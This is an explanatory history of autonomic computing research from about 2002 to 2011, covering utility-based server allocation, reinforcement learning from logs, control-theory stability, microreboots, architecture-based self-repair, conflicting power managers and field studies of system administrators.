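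A utility function gives every state a number, usually an amount of money, to show how much better one state is than another. This settles conflicts between goals in advance. Because the function is mathematical, engineers may also be able to split it into functions for lower-level components that add up to the original, which is hard to do with rules and goals. But the manager needs a model of what each possible setting would do and a way to search for the best one.

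People also have to supply the numbers, so whoever writes the policy now has to understand the business instead of the machine. Walsh and colleagues expected people to have difficulty supplying them for the parts of a large system, and Chess and colleagues thought a typical user should probably not have to choose the shape of a utility curve.

According to Telford, most of IBM's customers in April 2004 were still at stages earlier than any of these forms. Their staff set parameters by hand or wrote scripts to automate a series of actions.

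### Choosing a setting by calculation

Kephart later summarised the utility method in slides for IBM Research (2011). It starts with U(S), where S stands for the service attributes people care about, such as response time and cost. A manager cannot set the response time directly. It can set the controls C, such as the number of servers, and it can observe conditions O, such as incoming demand. It therefore needs a model, S(C; O), that predicts the service from the controls and the conditions. Substituting the model into the utility function gives a function of things the manager can set or measure:

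U′(C; O) = U(S(C; O))

The manager then chooses the controls that make this as large as possible under current conditions:

C* = argmax over C of U′(C; O)

For example, suppose the shop values its search service at U = 100 − T − 10n, where T is the response time in milliseconds and n is the number of servers, each costing 10. For the model it can use a formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, that Tesauro, Jong and colleagues (2006), in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, applied to IBM's test servers. If each server can process μ requests a second, and n servers share λ requests a second equally, the average response time in seconds is 1/(μ − λ/n). The IBM servers took about 8.3 milliseconds per request, so μ is about 120. Converting to milliseconds and substituting gives

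U′(n; λ) = 100 − 1000/(120 − λ/n) − 10n

At 200 requests a second, one server cannot keep up. Two servers respond in 50 milliseconds and are worth 30, three respond in about 19 milliseconds and are worth 51, and four respond in about 14 milliseconds and are worth 46, so the manager chooses three. If demand rises to 300 requests a second, three servers are worth only 20, four are worth 38 and five are worth 33, so it chooses four.

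The decision to add a fourth server follows from the utility function and the model, so nobody had to write a rule for it. If the shop decided that speed mattered three times as much, it would change T to 3T, and the manager would choose four servers even at 200 requests a second. These decisions depend on the model's accuracy. Tesauro and colleagues found that their formula predicted average response times to within 20% under steady load, but load isn't steady during a surge.

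### Unity, a prototype data centre

IBM researchers tried the method on real machines in Unity, a prototype data centre at the Watson laboratory. Each application had its own manager, which stored the application's utility function, its performance model and data on the demand it faced. A resource arbiter distributed servers among the applications without access to this information. It queried each manager for an estimate of how well its application would do with no servers, one, two, and so on.

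To answer, a manager forecasts demand and finds the best settings for each possible number of servers. Walsh and colleagues write the result as

Û(R) = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

where R is the number of servers and D′ is the forecast demand. The manager sends the arbiter only this list of values, and the arbiter picks the split with the highest total. Engineers can therefore add a completely new kind of application without altering the arbiter. The arrangement also separates fast decisions from slow ones. Managers adjust settings within seconds, whereas the arbiter typically works over minutes, because moving a server may involve clearing its current work and installing another program.

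*A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) describes a 575-second run in which two applications shared three servers. One simulated an electronic trading site and earned almost 1,000 points when it responded quickly and almost none when it responded slowly, with the drop centred on a response time of 30 milliseconds. The other was a long batch job that earned 200 points with one server, 300 with two and 350 with three.

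At first the trading site needed only one server, and the batch job had the other two. As demand rose, the arbiter moved a second server to the trading site. Then demand climbed so far that even three servers could not make the site fast enough to earn anything, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch job until demand fell again.

This was the correct decision under the utility function, since servers assigned to trading would have added no utility. But the function gave the same score to a very slow site and one that was down, while a customer halfway through a trade would probably prefer the slow one. In the 2006 version of the prototype, the researchers required each trading application to keep at least one server.

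Late in the run, the researchers moved the drop in the trading site's utility function from 30 to 40 milliseconds. The manager recalculated and found that fewer servers could now provide high utility. At the next peak, three servers were enough to give the site some utility. Changing this one policy altered the allocation across the whole system without requiring anyone to rewrite rules.

Unity also partly configured itself. Each component was meant to start with a description of its role and the address of a registry, a directory like the one Kephart and Chess had proposed. The component used the registry to find the policy repository, which held the policies people had entered. Unity ran several synchronised copies of the repository on different machines. A component called a sentinel checked that each copy still responded and reported failures to the arbiter, which arranged for a replacement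 to start on another machine.

Chess and colleagues admitted that the system "cheats", because the arbiter decided which other components to start instead of leaving them to assemble themselves. Only the policy repository could heal in this way, so a failure of the arbiter or the registry could still stop the whole system. The arbiter also ignored the overhead of moving a server. The run shows that the utility method could work with three servers and two applications, but Tesauro and colleagues acknowledged that much work remained before it could handle a real data centre.

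### Five servers and one wrong scale

A slightly larger example shows how the arbiter chooses and how it can choose badly. Suppose applications A and B share five servers and each needs at least one. A is worth −20, 40, 70 or 80 with one, two, three or four servers. The first value is negative because the company pays penalties when A is slow. B is worth 10, 30, 45 or 50 with the same numbers of servers. Demand for B then grows, changing its values to −30, 10, 60 and 75. Finally, somebody enters A's values ten times too large, perhaps by confusing two currencies.

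| Servers for A and B | Total at first | Total after B's demand grows | Total the arbiter calculates after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | −20 + 50 = 30 | −20 + 75 = 55 | −200 + 75 = −125 |
| 2 and 3 | 40 + 45 = 85 | 40 + 60 = **100** | 400 + 60 = 460 |
| 3 and 2 | 70 + 30 = **100** | 70 + 10 = 80 | 700 + 10 = 710 |
| 4 and 1 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 800 − 30 = **770** |

The arbiter starts with three servers for A and two for B, and moves one server from A to B when demand changes. Each split is worth 100. After the error, it gives A four servers and B one, and calculates that this split is worth 770. The true value is 50, half of what the company could have had.

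Multiplying only A's values by ten changes the best split because A's fourth server then appears to add 100 instead of 10, which is more than the 40 that B loses by giving it up. If B's values had also been multiplied by ten, the best split would have stayed the same. Walsh and colleagues assume that all utility functions share a common scale, such as a currency.

The arbiter receives only the totals that managers report, which makes new applications easy to add but prevents it from detecting a breach of this assumption. Feedback doesn't reveal the error either, because A's manager scores its results with the same faulty function, so the predicted and measured values are both 800. This is a small example of the mistaken goals that Kephart and Chess had warned about in 2003. Somebody has to compare the reported values with a figure from outside the system, such as the payments A's customers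 actually make. A ceiling based on the customer contract would also have caught this error.

### Learning from the log of an existing policy

The utility method still requires somebody to build the performance model. Tesauro and colleagues argued in 2006 that building the model takes a lot of expertise and labour, and sometimes original research, which conflicts with the aim of reducing human work. They wanted the system to learn the value of servers through reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions lead to higher rewards over time.

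IBM had already tried this on a running system. Tesauro's *Online Resource Allocation Using Decompositional Reinforcement Learning* had the learner allocate servers in real time, and *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems* (Tesauro, Das and colleagues, 2005) compared learning with a queueing model. The learner performed about as well as the model. It stored an estimate for each combination of demand and number of servers in a table, and it made one allocation in ten at random to try options it would otherwise have passed over. Both features are problems in a large system, because the table grows exponentially with the number of measurements and random decisions do more harm.

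The 2006 design kept an existing policy in charge, usually one based on a queueing model, while the researchers recorded what happened. Every five seconds the log gained an entry with the demand, the previous and new numbers of servers, and the revenue. Afterwards, a small neural network with 12 hidden units trained on the log for 10,000 to 20,000 passes. It learned Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s, by this rule:

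ΔQ(s, a) = α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the revenue just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the log, and α sets the size of each correction. The factor γ, which was 0.5, makes future revenue count for less. If the network's estimate for an allocation is 80, but the log shows revenue of 50 followed by a state and action estimated at 90, the target is 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Training then moves the estimate part of the way from 80 to 95. Once trained, the network gives the arbiter the values that the queueing model used to supply.

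When a system learns from logs, the existing policy stays in charge and keeps service acceptable while the data accumulate. An untrained learner making live decisions may allocate servers very badly, possibly for an impractically long time, and has to keep trying actions that it estimates to be inferior. There is also a theoretical reason to expect learning from logs to improve on the existing policy. If the true value of each action under a policy is known, always choosing the action with the highest value does at least as well as that policy. But a neural network may not converge on accurate values, so the researchers had to test the result.

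The experiments used eight servers, two copies of the trading application and a batch job. Each trading application earned between −150 and +50 per interval, depending on its response time. In the first kind of traffic, requests arrived at a rate that didn't depend on how quickly the site responded. In the second, a limited number of simulated customers each waited for a reply before sending another request. The trained network earned 10.0% more total revenue than the best queueing model with the first kind of traffic, and 11.9% more with the second. It improved on the weaker queueing models by 12.7% to 30.6%. Training on a log of random allocations also produced a profitable policy, even though those allocations lost an average of 23 per decision with the second kind of traffic.

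Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the queueing models, which overestimated how much the response time would change when a server was added or removed. As a result, the trading applications held more servers than they needed. After training on data from the best model for the first kind of traffic, the network increased the batch job's throughput by 12.7%, while the trading applications' response times rose by only 2.6%.

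The network also learned when to leave servers where they were. In a second set of tests, a reassigned server was unusable for 4.5 seconds, and the network's advantage grew to 16.4% with the first kind of traffic and 27.9% with the second. Under very heavy load, the queueing policy kept switching one trading application between seven servers and one, losing working time at every switch. The network held the application at five servers. It could learn how much working time such moves lost because the previous allocation was one of its inputs.

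The 27.9% is probably the least representative of these figures. The researchers made the delay last almost the whole five-second interval so that its effects would be obvious. Their queueing models ignored the delay from moving servers, though they acknowledged that more sophisticated models could include it. The gains of 10.0% and 11.9% are more representative, but they also come from simulated traffic on eight machines and from the researchers' own models.

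A log also covers only the situations that arose under the old policy. Tesauro and colleagues needed no experimental actions in their tests but expected that wider use would probably require some. They were exploring commercial use in two IBM products. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2007) later applied reinforcement learning to electricity use and performance together in *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

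The learned policy is harder to adapt to new goals or hardware than Unity's was. When the researchers edited the trading site's utility function in 2004, its manager could recalculate immediately because it kept people's goals separate from its knowledge of how the servers behaved. The network combines the two in a single set of learned weights, so it has to be retrained if the company changes a customer contract or upgrades its hardware. Tesauro and colleagues proposed returning control to the queueing model while a new log builds up.

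## Feedback control, fast restart and models of the system, 2002 to 2010

IBM's prototypes relied on models that predicted how servers would respond to a change, and even the best models were only roughly accurate under steady load. Between 2002 and 2010, three groups looked for ways to manage systems that nobody could predict well. Researchers at IBM used control theory to work out how strongly a manager can react before its own corrections cause trouble. A project at Berkeley and Stanford made recovery so fast that a wrong diagnosis did little harm. Software engineers gave the manager a model of the running system so it could check a change before making it.

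### How strongly to correct

Take a server that should be handling 300 requests at once but is handling 340, an error of 40. At each step its manager measures the error and removes a fraction k of it, for example by admitting fewer users. If e(t) is the error at step t, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t) = (1 − k) e(t)

Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks only if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k must be between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, the error halves at every step. With k = 1.5, it also halves, but the manager overshoots the target each time. At k = 2 the server swings between 340 and 260 requests for ever, and above 2 the swings grow.

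Managers rarely have fresh readings, partly because they average measurements to smooth out noise. If the manager always acts on the reading from one step earlier, the rule becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−1)

To see whether this settles, try a solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ, which gives

z² − z + k = 0

For k between 0 and 1/4, both values of z lie between 0 and 1, and the error fades smoothly. For larger k, the two values are complex numbers, and the error oscillates. The values are equal in size and their product is k, so each has size √k, and the swings are multiplied by √k at every step. The swings shrink only if k is below 1, so a single step of delay has halved the range of safe corrections.

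The table starts with the same error of 40 each time and assumes that the server was on target just before the surge:

| Step | k = 1.5, no delay | k = 1.5, one-step delay | k = 0.5, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | −20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | −20 | 20 |
| 3 | −5 | −80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −50 | −10 |
| 5 | −1.3 | 70 | −10 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 145 | −5 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −177.5 | 2.5 |

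In the third column, the manager does nothing at first because its latest reading predates the surge. It then makes a correction of 60 twice, because the reading it uses for the second correction predates the effect of the first. The readings are accurate, but they arrive too late for a correction of that strength.

The manager also needs an accurate estimate of how much effect its actions have. If turning away 10 users removes 20 requests instead of the expected 10, a manager designed for k = 0.6 is in effect applying k = 1.2. That value would be safe with fresh readings but not with delayed ones.

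Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues (2005), in *Self-Managing Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to real server software. They thought automation had remained limited partly because engineers did not understand how automated actions affect a system, especially its stability. One of their examples is IBM's Lotus Domino server. Its administrators want to regulate the number of requests in progress, but they can set only the maximum number of connected users, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. The researchers ran a standard workload, averaged the readings over each minute and fitted this model:

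y(t+1) = 0.43 y(t) + 0.47 u(t)

Here y is the number of requests in progress and u is the user limit, both measured as differences from their normal values. In the model, raising the limit by 100 adds 47 requests after one minute, 67 after two and 76 after three, and the increase levels off at about 82. A manager that measured the effect after one minute would detect little more than half of the eventual increase, and might raise the limit again when it should wait.

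Control engineers call the 0.43 a pole, and the values of z in the delayed example are poles too. On the Domino server, the remaining distance shrinks to 43% of its previous value each minute. A system settles faster when its pole is closer to zero, and it never settles if a pole is larger than 1 in size.

A stable loop can also settle at the wrong value. Diao and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose target changes from 0 to 2. Its output rises to 3.95 and then settles at 3, 50% above the target, after nine steps. They therefore assess accuracy, settling time and overshoot as well as stability.

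Diao and colleagues suggest keeping three web servers at 66% of capacity, so that if one fails the other two can take over its work. With four servers the target should be 75%, and somebody has to remember to change it when adding the fourth.

One administrator setting often affects several things at once. Diao, Gandhi and colleagues (2002), in *Using MIMO Feedback Control to Enforce Policies for Interrelated Metrics*, described an "impedance mismatch" on the Apache web server, where administrators want to control processor and memory use but can adjust them only indirectly, through tuning parameters. In the 2005 model of the same server, the maximum number of clients affects both processor and memory use, while how long an idle connection stays open affects only processor use. Separate control loops for processor and memory use would therefore work poorly, because the memory loop would keep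 disturbing the processor loop. A single controller that takes both measurements and sets both parameters can account for this interaction.

In the *IBM Systems Journal*, Diao (2003) presented control theory as a mathematical foundation that could give managers guaranteed performance. But the guarantee depends on the model, and engineers fit models like the one for Domino around one operating point. A surge that moves the server far from that point may make the model inaccurate. In 2005, Diao and colleagues still considered building the models a significant challenge.

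### Restarting before anyone knows the cause

Control theory is useful when a working system strays from its target, but a deadlocked program doesn't respond to corrections. Recovery-oriented computing, a project led by David Patterson at Berkeley and Armando Fox at Stanford, assumed that software will always have faults and concentrated on making services recover from them quickly.

Operators already relied heavily on restarting. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, cite an estimate that up to 80% of bugs in live systems have no fix available when they appear. Restarting often works anyway, because it frees leaked memory and returns the program to its starting state, which is usually the state its developers understand and have tested best. It also doesn't depend on the broken program working correctly. But restarting a whole server program interrupts all its users.

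A microreboot restarts one small component and leaves the rest running. To make this safe, developers keep all important data outside the components. Permanent records go in a database, and temporary ones, such as the contents of a shopping cart, go in a separate session store. If a restart interrupts a transaction, the database rolls it back. If a component calls another that is restarting, it receives a time to retry, and it can do so safely if repeating the request has no extra effect.

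Candea and colleagues converted an auction site modelled on eBay to this design and had 500 simulated customers use it at once. They injected three faults, ten minutes apart: corrupted internal records in a group of five linked components, a corrupted directory entry for the component that registers new users, and a temporary error in the most-used component, which lists categories. They compared restarting the entire server process after each fault with restarting only the suspect components.

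Restarting the process took about 19 seconds, while restarting a single component took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and restarting the group of five took 0.8 seconds. Over the three faults, 11,752 requests failed with process restarts and 233 failed with component restarts. The site served nobody during a process restart, but customers could still browse, search and bid while the registration component restarted.

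The test somewhat favours microreboots, because the researchers kept the session store inside the server process. A process restart erased it, so customers' requests kept failing after the server was running again. An external store would have prevented those later failures, but not the 19 seconds without service.

Fast restarts also make a crude diagnosis good enough. The recovery manager in the experiment had a list of the components behind each web address. Whenever a request failed, it added a point to every component on that request's path, and it restarted components whose scores passed a threshold. This method often blamed a healthy component. If the restart didn't help, the manager tried restarting the web component, the whole application, the server process and finally the operating system, then called an administrator. It also called an administrator if the same failures kept recurring,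 to avoid restarting components endlessly.

The averages from the experiment show how many mistakes such a manager can afford. A process restart lost 3,917 requests and a microreboot lost 78. Forty-nine useless microreboots followed by one that works would lose

50 × 78 = 3,900

requests, slightly fewer than one correctly chosen process restart. The manager could therefore be wrong 98% of the time and still do no worse. Waiting for a better diagnosis has a price too. With a fault in the busiest component, 102 requests failed during the first second of waiting, more than an average microreboot loses.

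Candea and colleagues found that redirecting traffic away from a server during a microreboot, as operators of server clusters usually do while a server recovers, caused more requests to fail. An average of 162 requests failed, because customers' sessions stayed behind on the recovering server, compared with 78 when the traffic was left in place. They also used microreboots to free leaked memory before it caused a crash, restarting components in turn whenever free memory ran low. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed with this method, compared with 11,915 when they restarted the whole process.

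*End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, an earlier study from 2004, showed that a safe restart may still fail to cure the problem. Of the 26 kinds of fault that Candea and colleagues injected, 17 responded to microreboots and two more disappeared without one. The other seven needed different treatment, such as repairing the contents of damaged database tables or fully rebooting to clear a memory leak in the operating system. The researchers found no systematic study of real faults, so they chose theirs on advice from colleagues in industry, and the counts are therefore not a cure rate for live systems.

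Plausible but wrong data caused the failures that were hardest to handle. In four of the 17 cases, a bad value had reached the database, and somebody had to correct it by hand after the service resumed. Swapping two users' identification numbers, for example, produces values that look valid. The researchers could detect an altered bid only by sending every request to a second, healthy copy of the site and comparing the answers, which few live services could do. With ordinary monitoring, the manager would probably have recorded these cases as successful recoveries.

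Restarts can also fail when components share resources in ways that the platform does not track. Candea and colleagues confirmed that if one component locks part of the database and shares its connection with another, restarting the first does not release the lock. Restarts suit long-running jobs poorly because they discard more work. Like the rollback in Kephart and Chess's accounting example, a restart cannot recall a payment that has already gone out. The same limit applies to AI agents working on live services.

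### A model to check changes against

Restarting doesn't help when every component works but the arrangement is wrong, for instance when customers reach a group of servers over a congested network link. Rainbow, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004), dealt with such problems by giving the manager a model of the system's architecture. Software architects commonly draw a program as a graph when designing it, with its parts as nodes and the connections between them as lines. Rainbow keeps this graph up to date while the program runs.

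Probes measure the running system, and gauges turn these measurements into properties of the model, such as the load on a server group or the bandwidth of a connection. Rainbow periodically checks the model against constraints the developers wrote. When it finds a violation, it selects a repair strategy, and a translation layer converts the repair into commands for real machines. This process is close to IBM's MAPE-K loop, with the architectural model as the main part of the shared knowledge.

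In the first case study, one constraint requires each client's response time to stay below a maximum. If a client exceeds it, the repair strategy checks the load on its server group. If the load is too high, Rainbow adds a server. Otherwise it checks the bandwidth between the client and the group and, if that is too low, moves the client to a better-connected group. If neither is the problem, the strategy makes no change and reports failure.

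The model also limits which repairs are acceptable. Another constraint requires every client to connect to exactly one server group. Suppose a plan removes an underused group to save money, but one client is still attached to it. A manager could try the plan on a copy of the model, detect that the client would have no connection, and reject the plan before changing the real system. Garlan and colleagues describe such constraints as "an envelope of allowed changes". Developers have to describe what must remain true after a repair, but they don't have to foresee every bad plan.

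A manager can check the likely results of a change in a similar way. In the second case study, when a videoconferencing system's cost per user rises above a limit, the strategy finds the cheapest gateway that can carry the current load and calculates the new cost per user. It moves people only if the new cost is below the limit, so it doesn't interrupt a conference for a gateway that is still too expensive.

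These checks cover only what the model contains. A server group may have a light load and a fast connection but lack the files that a client needs. If the model has no property for the files, moving the client there will pass every check. The information also has to be current, since another client could take the spare capacity between the check and the move. Garlan and colleagues left conflicts between performance and cost unresolved, suggesting that a utility function could settle them.

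The researchers tested Rainbow on an overloaded network of 11 machines and five routers. Clients were supposed to get answers within two seconds. Without repairs, once a client's delay rose above two seconds, it stayed above that limit for the rest of the half-hour run. With Rainbow, delays soon returned to acceptable levels. The result applies to one small system under the loads the researchers chose.

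Rainbow took several seconds to notice a problem and several more to fix it. In two videoconferencing scenarios, the repairs took 2.1 and 2.7 seconds, most of it spent changing the real system. Garlan and colleagues concluded that the approach suits lasting, system-wide problems. A manager this slow could easily make matters worse if it reacted strongly to brief fluctuations, as the delayed feedback example shows.

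A large part of the project's appeal was that most of its code could be reused. The prototype contained about 102,000 lines of code, and only about 1,800 lines of code and data were specific to the two case studies. Developers would still have to supply the constraints and strategies for each new kind of system, which takes more knowledge of that system than one might expect from so few lines.

Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee of Imperial College London proposed a broader arrangement in *Self-Managed Systems* (2007). They adapted it from robotics, where a machine has to keep its balance while it works out where to go next. Their design has three layers, which work at different speeds:

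| Layer | What it does | On a shop's website |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | Works out new plans from the goals people have set, which may take a long time | Devises a way to keep taking orders while every payment provider is down |
| Change management | Carries out an existing plan when the layer below reports a problem | Switches to the backup payment provider |
| Component control | Runs the components and their fast feedback loops, and reports what it cannot handle | Adjusts the number of servers and reports that the payment provider has stopped answering |

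In Kramer and Magee's design, a problem moves up only when the layer below cannot handle it, much as a slower loop in Ashby's theory acts when the fast one keeps failing. Fast corrections can therefore happen without waiting for planning, and without involving the planner in every change in traffic. Kramer and Magee offered the design as a framework for research. The top layer was the hardest to build because it has to create plans for situations its developers had not prepared for.

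### Managers that work against each other

A system can have several managers that would each behave well alone. Kephart, Chan and colleagues found this out by accident when they combined two IBM products on one server, as they report in *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs* (2007). A performance manager controlled how many requests the server handled at once, while a power manager adjusted the processor's clock speed every 64 milliseconds to keep electricity use below a cap.

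Processor use, clock speed and the number of requests in progress all swung widely. The researchers had expected the system to settle, because they held the number of clients constant and fixed the power cap at 100 watts. The performance manager used the previous five minutes of data to estimate how much processor work each request took. It assumed that the processor always ran at 3,000 MHz, but the power manager had usually slowed it down. A processor that is 80% busy at 2,000 MHz does 1.6 billion cycles of work a second, but the performance manager would calculate 2.4 billion and overestimate the work per request by 50%.

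When the performance manager's estimate of the work per request became too high, it admitted fewer requests. The server used less power, so the power manager raised the clock speed. The estimate then fell, the performance manager admitted more requests, power use rose, and the power manager slowed the processor again. This cycle repeated several times during a run of nearly three hours. Neither manager was malfunctioning, and an engineer testing either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

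Kephart and colleagues stopped the oscillation by also sending the performance manager the actual clock speed. They remarked that the need for this was perhaps unsurprising in hindsight, but they found it only after careful study, even though they were working with a single server and two products from their own company.

They could then try to save power by varying the cap. Their utility function gave a full score to any average response time up to one second, gave lower scores to slower times, and subtracted a penalty for power use. In runs of about ten hours, the server averaged 104.9 watts without power management. A policy the researchers worked out from a week of measurements reduced this to 95.3 watts, a saving of 9.2%. Reinforcement learning on 12 hours of data saved 8.4% with the same power penalty and 11.6% with a higher one, though more responses then took longer than a second.

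Much of the saving came from making fast responses slower. At one moment the unmanaged server answered in about 350 milliseconds using 109 watts, while the hand-made policy took about 900 milliseconds and used 97 watts. The utility function gave both response times the same value, so the hand-made policy scored higher because it used less power. The experiment did not test whether customers would also consider the two response times equally good.

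Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues (2008), in *No "Power" Struggles*, studied a more complicated combination at HP Labs. They took five kinds of power controller that companies could already buy:

- An efficiency controller slows a server's processor when it has little work.
- A server manager slows the processor when the server exceeds its power budget.
- An enclosure manager divides a power budget among servers in the same enclosure.
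- A group manager does the same for a rack or a whole data centre.
- A consolidation controller moves virtual machines, which are software copies of complete computers, onto fewer servers and turns the empty ones off.

The efficiency controller and the server manager both set the clock speed. When a busy server is running hot, the server manager lowers the speed to save power, and the efficiency controller raises it again because there is work to do. If the efficiency controller overwrites the server manager's setting, the server can stay over its power budget until it overheats. Raghavendra and colleagues ran the two controllers without coordination on one real server in their laboratory, and under sustained heavy load it went into thermal failover, an emergency response to overheating.

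The consolidation controller can start a slower spiral. Power caps reduce the amount of work that servers complete, and the controller may treat the reduction as spare capacity. It then moves more virtual machines onto those servers, which pushes them further over their power budgets and brings tighter caps. Part of the problem is that the usual utilisation figure does not account for processor speed. A fully busy server shows 100% whether its processor runs at its full speed of 1,000 MHz or at 533 MHz, although it has almost half its capacity in reserve at 533 MHz and none at full speed.

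The researchers solved this by letting only the efficiency controller set the clock. When a server exceeds its power budget, the server manager raises the efficiency controller's target for how busy the processor should be, say from 75% to 90%. The efficiency controller then slows the clock until the processor is that busy, which reduces power use. Higher managers set budgets for lower ones, and each server follows the smallest budget it receives. The consolidation controller corrects its readings for clock speed, takes the power budgets into account, and packs servers less tightly after a violation. The controllers run at very different rates, and the consolidation controller acts only once for every 500 clock adjustments.

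Raghavendra and colleagues tested this arrangement in simulations using records of 180 servers from nine organisations. They compared it with the same five controllers working independently. These are the results for small blade servers, in percentages:

| Server power budget | Controllers | Power saved | Performance lost | Server budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below maximum | Coordinated | 64 | 3 | 5 |
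| 10% below maximum | Independent | 72 | 12 | 8 |
| 20% below maximum | Coordinated | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% below maximum | Independent | 73 | 13 | 28 |

The independent controllers saved more electricity in both cases, but they did so by slowing customers' work and exceeding the limits meant to prevent overheating. The difference was greater with tighter budgets, where the coordinated controllers gave up some savings to stay within the limits.

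On a larger type of server with the looser budgets, the coordinated controllers had more violations than the independent ones (7% compared with 1%), although they lost less performance (6% compared with 19%). The simulations dropped any work that a server couldn't complete on time, whereas real customers' requests would have waited and added to the next period's load. The researchers sketched a stability proof for the efficiency controller and server manager together, under simplified conditions, but did not publish one for all five controllers.

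Partial coordination could be worse than none on some measures. When the researchers left the power budgets out of the consolidation controller's calculations but kept the other connections, power savings on the blade servers rose to 76%, but violations of server budgets rose to 23%, nearly three times the rate with fully independent controllers.

Both projects depended on knowing what each manager measured and changed. Slides from IBM Research (2009) show a further step, in which a coordinator much like Unity's arbiter queries the power and performance managers before deciding how many servers to switch on. This requires managers that can respond to its queries. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance*, pointed out that joint design is often impossible because no one can see the internal workings of every component.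 For example, a company that rents computing from a cloud provider may run its own performance manager on machines whose power someone else controls. Interactions between automated systems later contributed to much larger failures, including outages at major cloud providers.

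## Administrators and the first decade's results, 2003 to 2011

IBM wanted autonomic computing to take over administrators' routine work, but its researchers knew little about what that work consisted of, so a group from its Almaden laboratory in California went to watch. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, a 2004 paper by Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, describes visits of three to five days to large American service centres, where two researchers usually followed one database or web administrator a day. One researcher took notes and asked occasional questions while the other filmed, and the group collected nearly 200 hours of video. In a 2010 USENIX conference talk, *System Administrators in the Wild!*, group member Eben Haber put the eventual total at 16 visits to seven sites. The sample is small and comes from big centres with specialist teams, so it may not describe a firm where one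 person runs everything.

### Rehearsals, conversations and improvised tools

Administrators did much of their work before touching a live system. They could take live databases down only during short maintenance windows and could never lose data, so they might spend a week preparing a handful of commands. One site had three kinds of practice machine: one with no data, where administrators could try anything; one with sample data; and an exact copy of the live server. Rehearsing showed them whether the commands worked and how long they took, and let them practice recovering when something went wrong. By contrast, the accounting system in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* installs its new modules before testing them.

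Christine, a database administrator, was using a practice machine to rehearse moving tables to new storage, which she had not done before. While editing one of a colleague's old scripts, she accidentally deleted a semicolon, and the script failed partway. She and her colleague thought it had created a faulty table and tried one command after another to delete it, until they realised that the table did not exist. They took over an hour to return the machine to its starting point. Barrett and colleagues concluded that self-managing systems would need a quick way to undo changes and a warning before any irreversible command.

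At the same site, administrators started jobs by editing a list of timed commands. One of them set a backup to begin a minute later, then saw that she had picked the offline version, which would shut down the database while customers were using it. The names of the two commands differed by one character. She removed the line before the backup started. Haber told the USENIX audience that the researchers first thought this improvised method was insane but came to respect it, partly because few graphical tools give people time to change their minds. An autonomic manager that acts on a new policy immediately doesn't give them time either.

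Administrators often needed the right person's help to find a fault. George, a web administrator, was connecting a new web server to a second server that checked users' identities, on the other side of a firewall. He misunderstood which way the traffic on one port would flow, and the firewall was blocking it. The system's architect and the technical support staff relied on George's account of the machines, so his mistake misled them too. A colleague with his own access eventually found the problem. *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration* describes what is almost certainly the same session, which lasted two and a half hours and involved eight people. By the group's count, George spent about 90% of the time communicating with others and 9% using the computer itself.

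A manager with access to both servers might have found the blocked port much faster, since it would not have depended on George's account. Other obstacles were less suited to software. In three troubleshooting sessions, administrators spent about a quarter of their time on problems outside the original fault, such as finding the person who controlled access to a server and persuading her to grant it. Nobody understood a whole system, and one administrator said that if running it required such understanding, "we are lost".

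These observations changed how IBM's researchers thought about policies. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) gave the example of a seemingly simple rule to update an operating system every four months. Administrators may have good reasons to postpone an update, such as a program that might not work with the new version or a system that is too busy to stop. They would have to keep revising the policy, and the autonomic manager would have to interpret it flexibly. Haber saw a more basic barrier. Part of an administrator's job is to turn a company's goals into working systems, and no company writes those goals in a form a machine can read.

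A self-managing system also changes when no colleague has touched it. In *Dealing with Ghosts*, Russell, Maglio and colleagues (2003) argued that people must be able to understand, review and alter its actions, so it has to explain what it is doing and why. An administrator who finds six servers where there were four might suspect a colleague, an intruder or the autonomic manager. A log entry could show that the manager added two because the load was 90% and the target was 60%. The neural network that Tesauro and colleagues trained to allocate servers would be harder to explain, because its decisions depend on the combined effect of its learned weights.

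### Bainbridge's argument

Operators of industrial plants and aircraft had faced a similar change decades earlier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. In her account, designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

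Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. Studies of process operators had found that experienced ones could bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while beginners overcorrected and made it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may have lost that skill. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults also fades, and people acquire it mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

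An operator also has to know the plant's current state. On manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. But an operator responding to a sudden alarm must make the first decisions with very little information.

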